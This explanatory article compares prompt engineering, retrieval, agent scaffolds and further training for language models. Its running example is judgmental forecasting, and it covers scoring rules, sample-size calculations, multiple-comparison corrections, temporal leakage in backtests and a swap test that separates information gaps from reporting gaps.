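# When prompt engineering suffices and when a language model needs retrieval, scaffolds or training

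## What prompting, retrieval, scaffolds and training each change

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. People who use one for a particular job, such as answering medical questions or estimating the chance of an election, often find its first answers disappointing. To improve them, they can reword their instructions (prompt engineering), give the model relevant documents, wrap it in a program that lets it search and try again, or train it further. These methods take anywhere from a few minutes of typing to weeks of computing, and each acts on a different part of the system.

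### Weights and context

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In one example, the text is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for an answer. The likeliest next word is "Charles". The software adds "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, and the likeliest next word is now "Darwin". The software builds longer answers the same way. It usually draws each token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the likeliest one, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

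The probabilities of the next token depend on the model's weights and its context. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The *context* is all the text the model has at that moment, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents, and whatever the model has already written in reply. The model computes P(next token | context; θ), where θ is the weights.

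Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and gains most of its knowledge of language and the world. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer questions and follow commands, and preference alignment trains it to give the kind of reply that people preferred in side-by-side comparisons. After that, its weights stay fixed. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who study language, explains that a model in use applies what it learned in training and does not continue learning. If a user explains a coup to the model, the next user's conversation still starts from the same weights.

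The context is temporary, and its size is limited by the context window. Anthropic's overview page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words, for the model, which was released on 1 September 2026. Text that no longer fits in the window no longer affects the output. A model may also use some passages within the window better than others, so a fact in the context is likely, but not certain, to affect the answer.

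### The knowledge cutoff

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training text includes little or nothing. Anthropic defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. Cheaper models can have much earlier cutoffs. For example, Anthropic lists February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

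These dates are less reliable than they look. *Dated Data* (2024) compared reported cutoffs with the dates up to which models actually reflected particular sources, and found drastic differences for many models. This is partly because a snapshot of the web from one year contains many pages from earlier years. The paper gives the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 that actually learned the 2022 tax code.

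Asking the model for its training cutoff doesn't help either. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer stated January 2025 and the model answered April 2024, while *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating where training data end, detected boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had the same trouble with Qwen3, an open model with no official cutoff, which most often gave October 2023 or June 2024 when asked. They used the April 2025 release date of its weights instead, since the weights cannot reflect anything that happened later.

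### Forecasting as the test case

Some tasks show the difference between weights and context much better than others. A question about next spring is a better test than one about Darwin, because nearly every model has the answer about Darwin in its weights.

Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to plentiful numerical data. *Judgmental forecasting* uses research and reasoning to give probabilities for events where the data are too thin for that. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, illustrates the difference with the price of a property. Comparable sales and market trends support a decent statistical estimate of next year's price. If a newspaper then reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting and the building has begun to tilt, anyone can tell that this is bad for the price, but it is hard to include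 in the statistical model.

Judgmental forecasting suits a comparison of methods because it needs recent facts that pretraining can't supply, and because forecasts can be checked against what happened, without a panel of graders. A single outcome is little evidence of how good a forecast was, though. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that a 70% forecast can be well calibrated only in aggregate, so about three in ten such events should fail to happen. Researchers therefore score forecasts over hundreds of questions, with rules that reward honest probabilities.

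Researchers testing how well a model forecasts rarely wait for events to happen. The model's weights do not change after training, so researchers can test it on last month's news if the events happened after its training cutoff. The same questions may not work for newer models. Alur and colleagues note that a set of questions from 2023 about the 2024 US presidential election is useless for a model that has the result in its training data.

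Forecasting questions follow a fairly standard form. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the example "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?", along with some background (SpaceX had just called off a launch over a frozen valve) and an exact rule for what counts as yes. The rocket had to leave the pad intact and under its own power before midnight on 30 April, and it did so on 20 April.

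An invented question of the same form can run through all the methods. *Will country X hold a parliamentary election before 1 June 2027?* Someone puts it to a model in mid-December 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026. Country X last voted in 2025 and need not vote again until 2029, but on 20 November 2026 its government lost a budget vote and the smaller coalition party walked out. With only the bare question in its context, the model has X's constitution, electoral calendar and political history to go on, and nothing about the walkout. A reasonable forecast from that material might be 5%. (This figure and those that follow are only illustrations.)

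### Prompts and documents change the context

*Prompting* changes the instructions, examples or framing in the context and adds no new facts. For the election question, a better prompt might ask the model to state how often X has voted early, list reasons for and against, and then give a probability. Halawi and colleagues used similar prompts, which also had the model rephrase the question to make sure it understood. The prompt might also include a few past questions with worked answers, which is called few-shot prompting. Jurafsky and Martin report that such examples seem to work mainly by showing the task and the form of the output, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

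All this may bring out more of what the weights contain. For example, the output might now include the fact that X has had three early elections in forty years, and the forecast might rise from 5% to 8%. But the weights still contain nothing about the walkout, and rewording the prompt cannot add it.

*Retrieval* finds documents relevant to the question and places them in the context, without changing the model's weights. In Halawi and colleagues' system, a model writes search queries, a news service returns articles, and a model filters out the irrelevant ones and summarises the rest. The forecasting model then answers using the summaries. For country X, the context now includes a report of the lost vote and the walkout, and the forecast might jump to 50%.

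Pasting a news article into a chat window is retrieval by hand, so the difference between retrieval and prompting lies in what the added text contributes, not in the software that delivers it. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the retrieval system in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) fetches worked examples similar to the current task, which makes it closer to automated few-shot prompting.

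According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the retriever, because a model that receives the wrong passage will quote it faithfully. If the search for X returns an article about a coalition crisis from 2019, the forecast may be worse than it would have been with no article.

### Scaffolds change the program around the model

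A model on its own only produces text. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is a program that acts on that text. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a search query, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Retrieval in such a loop is *agentic* because the model chooses each search after seeing the results of the last one.

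*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its forecasting agent tools to search a news archive, open the full text of an article, and run code that the model has written, for instance to work out a base rate. In the election case, a first search might turn up the walkout. The agent might then read in the full article that the president has sixty days to appoint a new government, and search again for the state of the coalition talks. It can also keep a notebook of evidence and open questions and reuse it when it returns to the same forecasting question weeks later.

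A scaffold can also run many attempts. In the system of Alur and colleagues, several agents research the same question independently. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements and runs extra searches to resolve them, and a statistical formula adjusts the final probability. Suppose four agents put the election's probability between 45% and 60% and a fifth puts it at 90%. The supervisor checks the fifth agent's reasoning and finds that it mistook a local election date for a national one.

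Xu and colleagues treat these distinctions as a matter of degree. In their formal scheme, a forecaster has a set of permitted actions and takes some number of steps. A forecaster limited to one step, with answering as its only action, is a plain prompted model. Retrieval and scaffolds overlap heavily in practice. Agentic search changes both the facts in the context and the number and order of calls, so comparing the whole system with a bare prompt cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

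### Training changes the weights

The two main kinds of further training both alter the weights, so their effects persist into every later conversation.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on example inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting the weights to make each desired output more probable, token by token. A popular variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. To get their examples, Halawi and colleagues had a model forecast older questions in many different ways and kept the answers that were more accurate than the human crowd's. A model trained on a few thousand such answers about politics may well start its reasoning about X with the constitutional timetable and the history of early elections, because those answers began that way.

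*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, the algorithm used by Ye and colleagues and by Chandak and colleagues, grades each attempt against the average of its group. Training requires questions that have already closed, so the question about X can't be used yet. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market, with forecast dates from August 2025 onwards, just after the release of their starting model. If one of those events was an early election that did take place, an attempt that searched well and gave it an 80% chance would score higher than one that gave it 20%.

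Supervised fine-tuning requires good answers to imitate, while RL only requires a way to tell how good an answer was. People find forecasting hard, so detailed and correct reasoning to copy is scarce, but outcomes are plentiful. Chandak and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer RL for forecasting. Xu and colleagues add that RL can act on the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so a model trained inside a scaffold may learn to search differently.

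Neither kind of training teaches the model about the walkout on 20 November unless the trainer uses text written after that date. Both could still change how the model uses the news once a search has found it.

### The usual advice, as a hypothesis

Practitioners' rule of thumb is to improve the prompt first, add retrieval if the model lacks facts, and fine-tune if the problem is its behaviour, such as format, tone or habits of reasoning. The rule is plausible and easy to follow, but much of it circulates in guides that companies write for customers of their own models, and scholarly surveys tend to list the methods without testing the order. *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025), for example, suggests considering fine-tuning when a model does badly on a task, but also cites a recommendation to always try it. It is safer to treat the rule as a hypothesis,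 since one part can be wrong even if the others hold.

The advice to prompt first fails on the election question because the deciding fact is in neither the model's weights nor the prompt. It applies at most to tasks where the model already has what it needs, and how much a better prompt helps with those is an open question.

The advice to "retrieve for facts" implies that new information works better in the context than in the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested something close to this by giving models the same made-up information either in the context or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models drew more flexible conclusions from information in the context, with some exceptions. The gap narrowed when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context. This is decent support for the advice,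 although it comes from artificial datasets rather than news.

The best-known argument for using fine-tuning to change behaviour comes from a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. The researchers concluded that models get nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches the format in which to express it. Lecture notes from a 2026 Georgia Tech course describe that hypothesis as still debated and suggest that complex tasks probably need more varied examples.

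Forecasting is especially hard to divide into facts and behaviour, because searching is a behaviour that produces facts. Ye and colleagues report that their RL training improved both the evidence the model gathered and the probabilities it gave, so in their system training helped with a problem that the rule of thumb assigns to retrieval. Conversely, some faults of behaviour can be corrected without training. Language models tend to hedge, giving 60%, say, for an event that deserves 85%. This is clearly a fault of behaviour, but Alur and colleagues corrected it by applying a formula to the model's finished forecasts, without changing its weights.

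## Building a test that can show a real gain

Anyone who wants to check that rule of thumb, or just whether a new prompt beats the old one, has to score probabilities and collect enough questions to tell an improvement from luck. If the test uses past events, they also have to keep the outcomes hidden from the model.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Researchers average these scores over all the questions in a test. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

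For country X, the model put the chance of an early election at 5% without news of the coalition walkout and 50% with it. If the parties reconcile and no early election is held, the squared error is 0.0025 for the uninformed forecast and 0.25 for the informed one, even though the walkout was a good reason to expect an election.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest (best) average score over many questions by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when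 p = q.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, does not have this property, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit. It is a sensible measure for medical multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. For forecasts, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends it only as a sanity check.

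Calibration can mislead too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a test that asks of each one whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify the likely winner. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

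### Other scales and other question sets

Forecasting studies also use three other scales. The *multi-class Brier score*, used for questions with several possible answers, adds up the squared errors over all the answers. On a yes/no question it is double the ordinary score because it counts the same error twice. With four options, a forecast of 25% for each scores 0.75.

The *Brier Index* is 100 × (1 − √Brier), with the square root taken after averaging over the questions. Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. The index is not strictly proper, though it comes close when there are many questions. The same improvement in Brier score adds more to the index when the Brier score is already low. Going from 0.22 to 0.21 adds 1.1 points, while going from 0.12 to 0.11 adds 1.5.

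The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a *baseline score* of 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is a proper scoring rule and penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

| Forecast and outcome | Brier score | Multi-class Brier, two options | Brier Index, if every question went this way | Metaculus baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
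| 70%, event happens | 0.09 | 0.18 | 70 | 49 |
| 70%, event does not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 | 30 | −74 |
| 50%, either outcome | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 |
| 99%, event does not happen | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1 | −564 |

A reader can therefore compare two published scores only if they are on the same scale and come from the same questions. Alur and colleagues tested one system on several question sets, including two from ForecastBench, a benchmark that releases new forecasting questions every two weeks. The system scored 0.075 on 76 ForecastBench market questions, 0.108 on a broader set of 498 ForecastBench questions, and 0.126 on 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might think they came from two very different systems.

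The mix of questions can reverse a ranking. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only matches the base rate on the coin flips scores 0.125. One who only matches the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10. The second has the better (lower) score on this mix, but a person who cares about rare disasters would want the first.

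### Comparing methods on the same questions

Most of the variation in forecasting scores comes from how hard the questions are. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran 12 configurations of a forecasting agent on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. Question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in scores, and the choice of method explained under 3%. The remaining 35% came from run-to-run randomness and from different methods doing better on different questions. It is easy to forecast whether a sepsis vaccine will exist next month, but very hard to forecast next month's share prices. If one method is tested on more of the easy questions, the effect on its score can easily be larger than any real difference between the methods.

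A *paired comparison* removes most of the effect of question difficulty. Both methods answer the same questions, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other on each question. For example, Murphy's agent had a Brier Index of 73.3 over two rounds of questions, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5 but had entered only one of the rounds. On the questions that both had answered, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, which was well within the range of chance.

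To find that range, researchers often use a *bootstrap*. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then compute the difference between the methods on it. They repeat this thousands of times. If the difference often changes sign, the test does not show which method is better. Each draw should take a whole question with all its outcomes, because outcomes of the same question, such as a share price after 7, 30 and 90 days, are not independent evidence.

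### How many questions a test needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of questions for a paired comparison:

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Here d is the gain the researcher hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size d.

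*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic values for s, the standard deviation of the paired differences. It compared 37 prompts with a plain control prompt, and s for the Brier score ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, with a typical value of 0.11. Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed. With s at 0.11, the formula gives about 105 questions for a gain of 0.03 and (2.8 × 0.11 / 0.01)², or about 950, for a gain of 0.01.

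Without pairing, when each prompt has its own separate set of questions, a test needs many more questions. The Brier scores of GPT-4o, one of their models, had a standard deviation of 0.16 across forecasts, so detecting a gain of 0.01 would take about 4,000 questions per prompt.

A gain of 0.01 would reduce the Brier scores of leading systems, which are near 0.11, by about a tenth. But a test of a new prompt on 20 questions will probably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more, which few prompts are likely to produce. Even when a test of 100 questions finds "no significant difference", there may well be a real gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

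The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues describe a September 2024 test set about American politics and the economy in 2025, in which many answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner and answers accordingly has about an even chance of an excellent score, while one who averages over both possibilities will do moderately well either way. On a leaderboard of many systems, a forecaster who guessed the winner correctly would probably rank first. Adding questions from the same months does little to fix this, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

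### Trying many prompts

People rarely test just one prompt. If someone tests 37 useless prompts, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they can expect about two "significant" results. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 37 prompts needs a p-value below 0.00135. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the prompt had no effect. Bonferroni is so strict that it misses many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/37, the second with 0.05 × 2/37 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.

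These corrections greatly changed Schoenegger and colleagues' results. In simple tests, nine prompts appeared to beat the control, but only three did after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The simple tests also treated the answers as nearly 400 independent observations, although they came from four models answering the same 100 questions. In the main analysis, which also accounted for these shared questions, no prompt beat the control.

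A correction helps to decide whether a prompt works at all, but it does not fix the estimate of how well it works. Suppose 37 prompts make no difference and someone scores them all on 100 questions. With s at 0.11, each measured gain will typically be off by about 0.011 in either direction, and the best of the 37 will probably appear to gain about 0.02 by chance alone.

The solution is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and score it on a separate set. Only the chosen prompt is scored on the second set, so that score needs no correction, and a gain that came from luck will usually vanish. Keeping the two sets truly separate can be difficult. Murphy adjusted the agent's probabilities with a formula fitted to all the forecasts except the one being scored, but notes that the results may be optimistic because the fitting data could still include the same question with a different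 deadline. The safest second set consists of later questions about different events.

### Repeated runs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a new prompt may beat the old one by luck. Alur and colleagues collected 50 forecasts for each of their 1,610 market questions and found that the average score still varied a great deal depending on which single forecast they used for each question. The usual bootstrap misses this variation because it redraws the questions but keeps the same answers.

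Running each method several times on every question reduces the noise and shows how large it is. Both methods need the same number of runs, because averaging several forecasts improves accuracy by itself. The average of five runs would probably beat a single run of the same prompt. However, a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, as *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found by running 27 model configurations three times on each of 300 questions.

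The way a test scores failed runs can also create an apparent gain. In one of Murphy's early experiments, asking the model Kimi K2.5 to keep a running summary of its beliefs appeared to bring large gains. But the model had submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions without the summary, against 82% with it. Failed runs without the summary were scored as a forecast of 50%, while those with it were scored on the model's latest estimate. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from better handling of failed runs rather than better forecasting, and Murphy left the result out. The share of failed runs is worth reporting next to the score.

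### Leakage through the questions and the training data

Testing on past events avoids months of waiting for 950 answers, but information from after the supposed forecast date can reach the model, a problem called *leakage*.

Sometimes the choice of questions gives the answer away. Suppose someone builds a test in February 2027 from questions that already have answers, and one of them is whether country X will hold an election before 1 June 2027. That question can have an answer by February only if the election has already happened, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the test set of Halawi and colleagues had closed early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the date of the test.

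Training data are a more obvious route. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that interpret central-bank announcements, points out that a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring from a 2021 statement that it was about to rise. According to earlier studies that Ma and colleagues cite, telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably fix this.

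A vague memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving the honest forecast towards the true outcome. If the forecast moves a fraction w of the way, its error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so its Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest score. Suppose the honest forecast is 40% for an event that happens, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. If a half-remembered outcome moves the forecast to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Moving halfway to the outcome therefore gives 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give.

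Zhang and Stadie show that this kind of leakage can't be detected just by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, which is the usual check. They scored five leading models only on questions that closed at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, the pattern usually taken as a sign of leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of scoring can separate this effect from leakage without outside information. That information could come from a comparison with a similar model whose training ended before the events, or from a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually.

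It is simpler to avoid the problem by using only questions that closed after the model's release, or at least a few months after its published cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues suggest.

### Leakage through search

Asking about events after a model's training cutoff does not keep answers from leaking if the model can search the web. Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters, which are supposed to return only pages from before a chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited these filters on about 390 past questions from Metaculus, with roughly 100 pages fetched for each. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the date, and 41% had a page that gave the answer directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

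They found several ways for later information to get through:

- The site updates an old page. A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- An old article has new material around it. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The date on the page is wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers the question of whether there was one by 2024.

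El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and had it forecast 93 questions from 2025 whose answers had leaked. With only pages without leaks, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. With only pages that gave the answer or strongly pointed to it, the score was 0.108. A researcher who trusted the date filter might have credited retrieval with an improvement that was entirely due to leakage. The test is deliberately severe because it uses only questions with a direct leak. The same model also judged the pages and made the forecasts.

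Even with a perfect filter on the pages, the search engine's ranking could leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. The institute became world-famous only during the pandemic, and the engine's current ranking may well reflect that.

### Defences and audits

Murphy first chose models with published cutoffs earlier than the questions, and then set up four layers of defence against leaks through tools:

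1. The search engine filters results by date.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and discards any that contains later information, whatever its date stamp.
3. The tools that fetch data, such as share prices or Wikipedia pages, return only values and versions from before the forecast date.
4. The system blocks addresses where the answer is likely to appear, such as the prediction market that posed the question.

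To check the defences, Murphy had another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recheck 2,272 search results. The filter had caught 320 of the 341 results that Grok considered leaks. The 21 it missed made up about 1.5% of the nearly 1,400 results that reached the agent, but they were spread over 14 of the 76 questions (about 18%) on which the agent had searched the web. The filter had also removed 30% of the clean results, which could make the agent look worse than it would be in real use. No human checked Grok's verdicts. Ma and colleagues, who did have people verify their audit of a similar filter, found 1.37% leakage.

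Alur and colleagues also used a language model as a judge and checked 502 search traces by hand. The judge flagged 81 of them, but only 16 of these were real leaks, and it missed 9 others. From these figures, they estimated that about 1.65% of all their search results leaked. This may be too low, because the judge flagged 16% of the hand-checked traces but only 5% of the full set. Flagged traces were therefore overrepresented in the sample, which makes the judge's misses look rarer than they are. Applying the miss rate among unflagged traces (9 out of 421) to the full set gives about 3%.

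They also tested whether leaks on this scale could have changed their result. Their system's Brier score, without its final correction steps, was 0.1159. It rose to 0.1161 when they removed everything the judge had flagged, including the many false alarms, and to 0.1166 when they instead replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags. Both changes are under 0.001, which is reassuring, but neither test covers leaks that the judge missed.

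An audit for leaks with one model may not hold for another, even with the same search tools. When Alur and colleagues tried different models in their system, gpt-oss-120b got the best score, 0.108 against 0.120 for Claude Sonnet 4 (lower is better). They then found that 17% of its search queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The model was better at exploiting the leaks. A new prompt could also improve a score through leaks if it leads a model to search more, so each method in a comparison needs its own audit.

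Forecasting events that have not happened yet rules out this kind of leakage. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test of this kind over a week in August 2025. Their system scored 0.100 against 0.111 for the market prices, but only 64 of the markets had closed by the scoring date, too few to show a real difference. Live tests also need to block prediction-market sites, because a model can score well by copying the current market price.

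## Finding out what limits the model

A sound test shows how far a model falls short, but not why. Suppose a model gives country X a 5% chance of an early election when 50% would be reasonable. It may not have had news of a coalition walkout (missing facts), or it may have had the news and given it too little weight (poor use of facts). The prompt may not have made clear that the vote must take place before 1 June (an unclear task). The model may answer 5% on one run and 60% on the next (unstable answers). Or it may be unable to do part of the task, such as working out an election timetable from a constitution, however clear the instructions are (a missing skill).

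Each cause calls for a different remedy. OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* treats prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning as solutions to different problems, rather than as the usual fixed sequence of steps. It compares missing facts to taking an exam without the textbook, and inconsistent behaviour to taking it without having gone to class.

The guide's GPT-4-era example is correcting errors in Icelandic sentences. The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 62 with plain instructions, 70 with three worked examples and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered the score by four points. The model was already good enough at Icelandic and needed training on the task, so the retrieved examples probably only added noise.

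### The information gap and the reporting gap

Ye and colleagues give a formal version of part of this idea for forecasting. Their Proposition 1 compares three forecasts of the same event:

- q is the best possible forecast from everything published by the forecast date.
- qᴴ is the best possible forecast from only what the agent found, plus any notes it kept from earlier dates.
- p is the forecast that the agent gave.

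The *information gap* is the loss from having qᴴ instead of q, because the agent missed something. The *reporting gap* is the loss from giving p instead of qᴴ, because the agent made poor use of what it had. Write D(a, b) for the expected loss from reporting b when the right probability is a. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the agent's expected shortfall against an ideal forecaster who has read everything is

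shortfall = E[ Σ ( D(q, qᴴ) + D(qᴴ, p) ) ]

The sum is over the dates on which the agent forecasts the event, and E is the average over questions and agent runs. For the Brier score on a yes/no question, D(a, b) is (a − b)².

Suppose the agent researching country X finds the report of the walkout but misses an article about the coalition talks. Given only the walkout, the best forecast is 50%. The missed article is equally likely to report that the talks have collapsed, which would make the best forecast 75%, or that they are going well, which would make it 25%. Either way, the information gap is 0.25² = 0.0625. The agent then underreacts to the walkout and answers 40%, which adds a reporting gap of 0.1² = 0.01.

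The total is 0.0725, which can also be calculated directly. The agent's answer of 40% is 35 points too low if the talks have collapsed and 15 points too high if they are going well, and the average of 0.35² and 0.15² is the same number. The agent's expected Brier score is 0.26, and the other 0.1875 comes from uncertainty that even the ideal forecaster can't remove.

The two gaps add up only on average. For example, if the talks have in fact collapsed, the loss is 0.1225. The proof works because qᴴ is the average of q over all the situations in which the agent would have found the same material, so the overshoots and undershoots cancel. The proof also assumes no leakage, because a model that has partly memorized the outcome has information that appears in neither q nor qᴴ.

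The information gap covers missing facts. The reporting gap covers everything that goes wrong after the search ends, including misreading, bad arithmetic, hedging and random variation between runs. An unclear task can widen both, since an agent that misunderstands the question will also search for the wrong things. Proposition 1 does not give the size of either gap, because nobody can observe q or qᴴ. It also does not guarantee that training to improve the score will shrink both.

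### The AlphaBet swap test

To separate the two in practice, Ye and colleagues swapped evidence between models. They started with the original GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, and AlphaBet, a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Both models researched 797 forecasting tasks from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays past events as a series of dated forecasts. The tasks covered 230 events that closed between March and May 2026, with three to eight forecast dates per event.

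Each version researched every task four times. Ye and colleagues saved the titles, sources, dates and snippets in its search results and the text of the articles it had opened, but discarded its queries, reasoning and forecasts. They then gave the saved material to "readers", models without tools, and asked for a forecast. The readers were the two versions of GLM-4.5-Air and two outside models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each reader also forecast from the question alone.

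The scores below are multi-class Brier scores, so lower is better. The questions had about eight possible answers on average, and a forecaster who divided the probability evenly among them would score 0.771.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found by the original GLM-4.5-Air | Articles found by AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained (AlphaBet) | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
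| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

For GLM-4.5-Air, the table gives a ladder from the worst score to the best:

1. With no articles, the original model scores 0.801.
2. With the articles it found itself, it scores 0.702, a gain of 0.099.
3. When the trained model reads the same articles, the score is 0.642, a further gain of 0.060.
4. When the trained model reads the articles that the trained agent found, the score is 0.628, a further gain of 0.014.

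About 57% of the total gain of 0.173 came from having articles at all, 35% from a better reader and 8% from better searching. All four readers did better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original's, by 0.011 to 0.016. So the articles were more useful in general, not just to the model that had learned to find them.

The "no articles" column shows how little a model's general ability helps when it lacks recent facts. GPT-5.6 Terra, by far the strongest reader, scored 0.725 without articles, only slightly better than the even split. The original GLM-4.5-Air did better (0.702) with articles. Without them, it did worse than the even split, which means it gave confident forecasts on questions it knew little about.

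The percentages depend on the order of the steps. If the ladder starts with training the reader, before adding any articles, the score goes from 0.801 to 0.765, which is 21% of the total gain. The articles then account for 71% and the better searching for 8%. The same articles improve the trained reader's score more than the original reader's (0.123 against 0.099), and this extra gain from combining training and articles counts toward whichever step comes second.

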